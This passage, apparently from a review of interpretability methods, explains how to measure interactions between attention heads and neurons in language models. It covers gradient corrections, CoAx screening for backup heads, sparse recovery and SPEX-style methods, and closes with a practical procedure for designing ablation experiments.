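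*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches of a small sample of components to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so the method adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used to patch the highest-ranked neurons exactly.

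Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual recall, correcting for each head's typical error on earlier prompts reduced the error in the head's estimated average effect by 75% to 79%. The same procedure increased the error by 52% for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, so corrections learned on some prompts do not always transfer to others. Both studies' corrections are for predicting the effect of patching one component, and neither supplies the terms needed for a joint patch.

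### One gain for all components

Erramilli tested an even simpler correction, which multiplies every gradient estimate by the same number, called a gain. The model was a small transformer trained on sequences from two random processes with hidden states. It had 32 components, each of which was one layer at one token position. Erramilli perturbed several components at once, measured the response, and fitted the gain on some sets of components before testing it on others.

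At the larger of two push sizes, the uncorrected gradients overestimated the responses because the network was saturating. Correcting them with a single gain raised the average held-out R² from 0.818 to 0.960, close to the 0.969 from an additive model fitted directly to the measured responses. At the smaller size, R² rose from 0.943 to 0.963. The correction needed only eight measured combinations to reach about 0.95 at either size.

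Multiplying all the estimates by a constant gain works when they are too large or too small by roughly the same factor, but it can't create an interaction. If attribution patching predicts damages of −g_A and −g_B, a gain of c changes the joint prediction to −c × (g_A + g_B), which is still the sum of the two rescaled single predictions. For a × b, a gain of 0.5 gives the correct joint damage of 1 but halves both single damages, which were already correct. For min(1, a + b), the estimates are zero and remain zero under any gain.

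Erramilli demonstrated this in an artificial system with 64 components and four known effects, two of which came from pairs of components. One pair's effect did not appear in the gradient, and the other pair behaved like redundant components. Even with 256 measurements, the gradient estimates, their single-gain and multiple-gain corrections, and exact single patches all had a held-out R² below 0.5. More measurements would not have helped, because none of these models included a term for pairs.

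### Measuring pairs with gradients

The same Hessian-vector products that correct single estimates can also measure cross terms. Multiplying the Hessian by component A's change shows how the gradient for every other component responds to that change, which gives all of A's cross terms at once.

In Erramilli's artificial system, attribution patching combined with Hessian-vector products found at least 99% of the interacting pairs and predicted new responses with an R² of at least 0.95. This took 12 products at the smaller push size and 24 at the larger. The method could take advantage of the fact that only two of the 2,016 possible pairs interacted. It also needed the ordinary gradients, since the pair terms alone gave an R² of only 0.36 at the smaller size and 0.60 at the larger.

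These results come from a system that Erramilli built to have an exactly quadratic response, so the curvature at the clean run describes a push of any size. This may not hold in a trained transformer. For the redundant pair in min(1, a + b), the clean Hessian is zero, so a Hessian-vector product would miss the interaction just as the gradient does. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding backups that are already saturated in the intact model.

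Zhang and Wang do not measure the cross terms, and they estimate that the number of products needed would grow with the square of the number of components. In principle, one product per component is enough, because each product gives that component's cross terms with all the others. For the heads of GPT-2 small, that means 144 products per prompt rather than 10,296. Millions of neurons would still require a lot of computation, and the results would describe only small changes around the clean run.

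Random directions could reduce the computation further. Zhang and colleagues assign each component a random sign, compute one Hessian-vector product for the combined direction, and multiply each component's entry by its own sign. This gives the component's own curvature plus a randomly signed sum of its cross terms, which they treat as noise and average out over many draws. Multiplying A's entry by B's sign instead would leave G_AB on average. The other cross terms would then be the noise, so this works best when few pairs interact.

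Researchers can also average second derivatives along the path between the prompts, as the earlier method Integrated Hessians does. This can detect the bend in min(1, a + b) that second derivatives at the clean run miss, and it gives the redundant pair a different sign from a × b. But it requires many more gradient calculations, and Zhang and Wang considered it impractical for their models with 8 billion or more parameters. For one pair that a researcher already suspects of interacting, the four runs that define I(A,B) are simpler and give an exact value.

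*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 1,024 subsets of ten heads on the IOI task instead of using gradients. It found substantial pair-level contributions from L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11, which single-component patching had missed in the same experiment. A more accurate gradient estimate would also have missed these heads, because it would only approximate the single-component patches more closely.

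## Combined ablations as double-mutant screens

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, few enough to test them all. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating each head once took 2.9 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that rate, ablating every pair would take about three and a half minutes, and every triple less than three hours. The model's 36,864 neurons form 679 million pairs, which would take about five months at the same rate. Running time also rises quickly in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and ablating each one once took 180 seconds, so its pairs would take about a day and its triples about a year.

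For most models, then, researchers have to choose which combinations to run. They can remove one fixed set of components and test each of the others with that set missing, as yeast geneticists do when they cross a query strain with thousands of other mutants. Or they can ablate many random combinations and infer the interactions from the results.

### Splitting a joint effect into terms

The interaction term I(A,B) extends to any number of components. The damage from removing a set is the sum of one term for each non-empty subset of it, where the term for a single component is just its own damage. For three components:

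D(A, B and C) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C)

Mathematicians call this a Möbius expansion. Rearranging it gives the three-way term:

I(A,B,C) = D(A, B and C) − D(A and B) − D(A and C) − D(B and C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

For three components, the expansion has seven terms, one for each non-empty subset, so it fits any set of measurements exactly. It simplifies the description only if most of the terms are close to zero.

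The next table applies it to three small networks that each output 1 when intact and 0 when all three components are gone.

| | Any one component is enough | All three are needed | Each adds one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing one | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Damage from removing two | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Damage from removing all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I for each pair, third component intact | 0 | −1 | 0 |
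| Three-way term | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| I for each pair, averaged over the third being present or absent | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each component | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second column, the terms add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as they should. The three-way term is +1 both when the components back each other up and when they all depend on each other, so its sign can't be interpreted without the pair terms.

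The averaged pair values come from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which geneticists use to describe epistasis across many genetic backgrounds. Computer scientists call it a Fourier transform. For a set T of components, the coefficient is

F(T) = average over all removed sets S of (−1)^m × D(S)

where m is the number of members of T that S removes. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its interaction averaged over every state of the other components. In the first network, every single and pair effect is zero as long as the remaining components are intact, but the averaged pair interaction is +0.5. Experiments that remove random combinations can therefore detect a group of three backups that single and pair ablations both miss.

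Shapley values reduce the expansion to one number per component. A component's value is the damage from ablating it alone, plus half of every pair term it belongs to, a third of every three-way term, and so on. In the second network, each component's value is 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = ⅓. The values always add up to the total damage, which makes them useful for dividing credit, but they are identical for all three networks in the table, so a researcher who wants to know how components interact needs the separate terms.

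### Removing a known set and screening the rest

*Conditional Co-Ablation* introduces a method called CoAx, which looks for components that matter more once a chosen primary set is gone. On the IOI task, the primary set is the three Name Movers, which leaves 141 heads as candidates. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and save the logits of all 50,257 tokens at the position of the answer.
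2. Zero each candidate alone and record the change in every logit.
3. Zero the whole primary set and save the resulting logits as a second baseline.
4. Zero the primary set together with each candidate, and record the change in every logit from the second baseline.
5. Calculate the size of each candidate's effect in steps 2 and 4. The candidate's score is the second size minus the first.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit by the same amount has size zero because it doesn't alter the probabilities. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer or which heads are backups.

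Subtracting a head's effect in the intact model serves the same purpose as correcting a yeast colony's size for the effects of the single deletions. Without this step, a head that matters equally before and after the removal would rank above a weaker head that becomes important only after it.

The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interaction terms with members of the primary set. For three Name Movers there are seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one with all four heads. CoAx measures their sum in 283 ablated runs over the prompts, two for each candidate and one for the primary set. Measuring the pair terms alone would take 567 runs. But the sum doesn't show which Name Mover a backup responds to, and positive and negative terms can cancel each other.

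Comparing only the sizes of effects can also miss a head whose effect reverses direction. The damage from removing L11H2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24 when the Name Movers are gone, so the size of its effect on the logit difference shrinks even though the interaction is large. CoAx uses all the logits instead of just the logit difference, so its score for L11H2 may still be positive.

### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

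The study's proof that a dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model uses a small example. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. Two candidates, b and n, both have an activation of 1, and the output is

q + (1 − q) × b

Candidate n does not appear in the formula, so it never affects the output. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so zeroing b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0. The two candidates therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and any score calculated from these must be the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, the output equals b. Zeroing b now lowers the output from 1 to 0, while zeroing n still has no effect.

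The proof shows that a backup can be invisible, but real backups may not be. The IOI backups, for example, already contribute to the answer in the intact model. The proof also doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other. The outputs of the IOI backups tend to grow and shrink with those of the Name Movers from prompt to prompt, and ranking heads by this correlation identified the backups almost as well as CoAx did, without any ablation.

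### How well the screen works

The study tested how well different scores ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. In this table 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

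The best score from the intact model was only 0.665. Taking the difference between the two conditions raised every method above 0.9, so this comparison matters more than how the study measured each effect. The gradient versions are useful for large searches because plain attribution patching needs only one forward and one backward pass in each condition, but unlike CoAx, they require a known right and wrong answer. The pair terms alone gave 0.927, so higher-order interactions added little to the ranking.

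CoAx's top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and its top 20 included about six. CoAx may have been right to leave some of them out, since several barely respond to the Name Movers. The original labels also came from knocking out the Name Movers, which could favour a method that repeats the same knockout. To check this, the researchers built a second list without knocking out any heads. It included heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer in the intact model. Three were documented backups, and the other two were L11H1 and L11H6. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, while single ablation scored 0.444.

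The result depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three, the researchers selected 16 that matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and overall size of the change in the output. Using each of these sets as the primary set gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Leaving Name Movers out of the primary set lowered the score less than adding unrelated heads. A single Name Mover gave a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score to 0.74.

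The researchers also tested whether CoAx could complete a circuit that lacked its backups. They removed the Name Movers from both the full model and the circuit, and measured the gap between the resulting drops in logit difference. The gap was 0.47 for the incomplete circuit, 0.30 with the documented backups added, 0.24 with CoAx's top eight heads and 0.50 with eight random heads. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal gave the smallest gap, 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap alone therefore does not show that the added heads are backups.

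In a stricter test, the researchers removed CoAx's eight heads along with the Name Movers, and compared the result with removing the Name Movers and the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. CoAx did only modestly better than random selection, partly because half of the heads it selected are not documented backups.

Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. To measure how much repair each head provided, the researchers removed various primary sets, then froze individual heads at their intact outputs. CoAx scores correlated positively with this repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

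They then studied the copying of repeated random tokens in eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model they removed four induction heads plus ten heads chosen by CoAx. In all eight, this did more damage than removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. However, the test measured total damage instead of interactions, so any method that finds heads important for copying should do well. Attribution patching with GradDrop, applied to the intact model, did about as well on average (6.9 times the damage from random heads, compared with 6.7 for CoAx).

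CoAx also requires the researcher to supply the primary set. Ranking heads by ablation can fail to find one, for the same reason that the backups are hard to find. Denoising may be a better starting point. On the IOI task, it ranks two of the three Name Movers first and second, while noising ranks one of them near the bottom. A researcher with no reason to suspect a particular set can use each head in turn as the primary set. This is the same as testing every pair and gives each head an interaction profile like those geneticists compile for yeast genes.

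### Inferring interactions from random combinations

The second design doesn't require a primary set. Suppose a run removes heads A, B and C. The damage is the sum of three single effects, three pair terms and a three-way term, so the run provides one equation with seven unknowns. Runs that remove other combinations provide more equations. If only a few of the unknowns are far from zero, a researcher can use sparse recovery to find them with many fewer equations than unknowns.

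Erramilli first tried the method without interactions, on the small transformer with 32 components described earlier. Four components accounted for 98% of the total squared effect. Twelve measurements, each perturbing several components at once, were enough to predict the effects of new combinations with an R² of 0.935. A method that did not assume sparsity needed 32 measurements to do as well.

To find interactions, Erramilli used the artificial system with 64 components, which has two single effects and two pair effects. He added a term for every product of two components, a step he calls lifting. This gave 64 + 2,016 = 2,080 possible terms, only four of which matched real effects. The fitting procedure started with no terms and repeatedly added the one that best explained the remaining error. It needed 64 measurements at the smaller push size and 72 at the larger one to find at least 99%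 of the interacting pairs and predict new combinations with an R² of at least 0.95. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements.

The system was close to ideal for this method because it had very few effects, and none of them involved three components. Even so, the method needed more measurements than a common rule of thumb predicts. For k real terms among N possible ones, the rule gives roughly k × ln(N/k), which is 25 here.

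### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended sparse recovery to interactions among more than two parts. They wanted to explain which words or sentences in a prompt affect a model's output, so they masked parts of the prompt instead of ablating components. The same mathematics applies to both. SPEX estimates Walsh–Hadamard coefficients as follows:

1. Choose a structured family of masks that sorts the coefficients into 256 bins. Measuring the output under these masks gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
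2. Repeat the measurements with some words switched from masked to unmasked, or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction includes an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the interaction. For example, if the sign changes when A or B is switched but not when any other word is, the interaction is between A and B.
3. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which may leave other bins with only one large coefficient, and repeat.

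Kang and colleagues switch groups of words chosen with an error-correcting code. This needs far fewer repeats than switching one word at a time, which would require one for every word, and it still works if noise flips some of the signs. They also sort the coefficients into bins in three different ways, because two that share a bin in one sorting will probably be in different bins in another.

With their settings, screening n parts takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 27,500 runs, more than testing every pair would take. The method saves runs when looking for higher-order interactions, since 144 heads form 481 million sets of five.

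In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of parts has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. They checked the assumption by running SPEX on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For the largest interactions, more than 80% of the subsets formed by leaving out one member were also among the largest.

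ProxySPEX measures the output under random masks and fits a set of small decision trees to the results, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can represent an interaction between A and B by splitting the data by whether A is present, then splitting only one of the two groups by whether B is present. Butler and colleagues calculate the coefficients exactly from the fitted trees and keep only the largest, of which about 200 were enough in their tests.

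Redundant components can be hierarchical in this sense even if ablating one or two of them has no effect. In the network where any one of three components is enough, all seven coefficients have the same size (1/8), so the trees can find the single and pair coefficients first and build up to the triple.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three groups of three layers, one each from the beginning, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads per group. For each group, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 questions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

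They then used the fitted model to decide which heads to keep when removing a given number. On the remaining 111 questions, keeping the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those chosen with an additive model or the best of 5,000 random choices. This held for all three groups of layers and at every number of heads they tested. This is evidence that interactions help predict which heads the model can do without, although the questions all came from one subject.

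Interactions, especially those within a layer, also accounted for more of the fitted model's variation in deeper layers. However, some of the interaction within layers comes from the experiment. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues multiplied the output of the remaining heads by 32 divided by the number left. Removing one head therefore strengthens every other head in its layer, which can create interactions even if the heads would not otherwise interact. The rescaling was the same in every layer, so it does not obviously explain why interactions increased with depth.

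Measuring the output by accuracy may have created further interactions. Repeating the study with logit differences and without the rescaling would show more clearly how the heads interact.

### Comparing additive and pairwise models

A model with pair terms always fits the data used to build it at least as well as an additive one, because it has more parameters to adjust. With 144 heads, the additive model has 144 effects to estimate and the pairwise model has 10,440. The useful comparison is therefore on combinations that neither model has seen:

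1. Split the measured combinations into three sets, for fitting, tuning and testing.
2. Fit both models on the first set, and use the second to choose how strongly each one should shrink small effects towards zero.
3. Compare their errors on the third set.
4. Repeat with different splits, and with resampled prompts, to see whether the difference is stable.

The additive model should fit as well as possible, because a poor fit makes interactions look more important than they are. The weakest version adds up the damage from single ablations. Suppose A and B back each other up, so the damage is 0 if either one is missing and 1 if both are. Adding the single effects then predicts no damage for any of the four combinations of A and B, which gives an R² of −0.33. An additive model fitted to all four measurements assigns an effect of 0.5 to each component and explains two thirds of the variance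 (R² = 0.67), even though the damage comes entirely from an interaction.

The DNABERT-2 experiment by Tzanakakis and colleagues shows the same problem in a trained model. At half strength, refitting the single effects accounted for about 59% of the improvement in R² from the sum of single effects to the model with pair terms. Without the fitted additive model, all of that improvement would have seemed to come from interactions.

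A strong baseline should also allow for a nonlinear output scale, or for the effect of removing similar heads to grow more than proportionally with the number removed. Erramilli's additive model for the IOI task did the latter, and pair terms still improved its predictions. This is better evidence of interactions between the groups than an improvement over a linear model would have been.

Even a large interaction between A and B won't affect the result if no test combination removes both.

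### When the inferences fail

**Interactions may not be sparse.** If 4% of the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interacted, the same fraction as in yeast, there would be about 410 pair terms and up to 144 single effects to find. The rule of thumb gives about 1,600 runs, but Erramilli's system needed almost three times as many as the rule suggested, so 4,000 to 5,000 might be more realistic. That is about half the number needed to test every pair directly, and higher-order interactions would reduce the saving further.

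**Interactions may not be hierarchical.** The extreme case is a parity check, where the output depends on whether the number of components present is odd or even. With five components, the only large coefficient is the one for all five, so the terms for fewer components don't help to find it. Butler and colleagues simulated ten five-way interactions without any interactions among fewer components, and the decision trees did poorly.

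Removing many components at once can break the model. The fitted interactions then describe how a damaged network behaves, which may have little to do with normal operation. Removing fewer components per run reduces this problem but makes interactions harder to measure, because fewer runs remove both members of a given pair. About a quarter of runs do so when each run removes half of the components, compared with about one in 2,500 when each removes 2%.

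**Noise builds up in higher-order terms.** A pair term combines four measurements and a three-way term combines eight. If the measurement errors are independent, a pair term has twice the error of a single measurement, and a three-way term has 2.8 times the error. For example, an accuracy of 70% on 120 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a pair term would have an error of about 8 points and a three-way term about 12. Using the same questions in every run cancels part of this error. Averaging over many backgrounds also helps, and Kang and colleagues chose the Walsh–Hadamard transform because it amplifies noise less than the Möbius expansion.

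Noise makes estimates of an interaction's size inaccurate before it hides the interaction. Erramilli added random noise to 96 measurements of the artificial system. At the smaller push size, predictions stayed accurate up to a noise standard deviation of 0.01, while the right pairs could still be identified at 0.05. At the larger push size, the corresponding levels were 0.05 and 0.2. A noisy screen can therefore help find candidates even if its estimates are poor.

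If every run that removes B also removes C, the data can't show which of them interacts with A. Erramilli created a similar problem by giving an irrelevant component the same pattern of removals as a relevant one. Separate test combinations, in which the two patterns differed, helped him reject the irrelevant component. He did not test the harder case, in which a false pair has the same pattern of removals as a real pair.

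**Testing many pairs produces false positives.** If no heads in GPT-2 small interacted, testing all 10,296 pairs at the 5% significance level would still flag about 515 on average. The largest estimates are also likely to be overestimates, because chance errors help put them at the top of the list. Measuring the top pairs again on new prompts addresses both problems.

### Choosing a design

The best design depends on how much the researcher already knows. The table gives the number of ablated runs over a set of prompts, not counting the intact run.

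| Question | Design | Ablated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Do two particular heads interact? | Remove each one, then both | 3 |
| How do ten suspected heads combine? | Remove every subset | 1,023 |
| Which heads back up a known set? | Remove the set and screen the rest with CoAx | 283 for the three Name Movers |
| Which pairs interact anywhere in GPT-2 small? | Remove every head and every pair | 10,440 |
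| Which larger groups interact, with no suspects? | Remove random combinations and fit a sparse model | 5,000 per group of 96 heads in the Llama study |

A practical procedure is:

1. **Choose the output measure and replacement value first.** A logit difference is usually better than accuracy, because it avoids interactions caused only by a curved scale.
2. **Use the most direct design that is affordable.** Testing every pair requires no assumption about sparsity, and in a small model it takes only minutes. If there are too many components, attribution patching with and without a primary set can produce a shortlist.
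3. **Start random designs with an additive model.** Add pair terms only if they reduce the error on new combinations by more than the measurement noise, and add three-way terms only if a clear pattern of errors remains.
4. **Check how far the ablations push the model.** Repeat some runs with fewer components removed, or with replacement values from a matched prompt. An interaction that disappears may have come from breaking the model.
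5. **Measure the largest interactions directly on new prompts.** For a pair, this means removing each component alone and then both together.
6. **Investigate the mechanism separately.** The sign of an interaction doesn't identify its cause, but single ablations and freezing can narrow down the possibilities.
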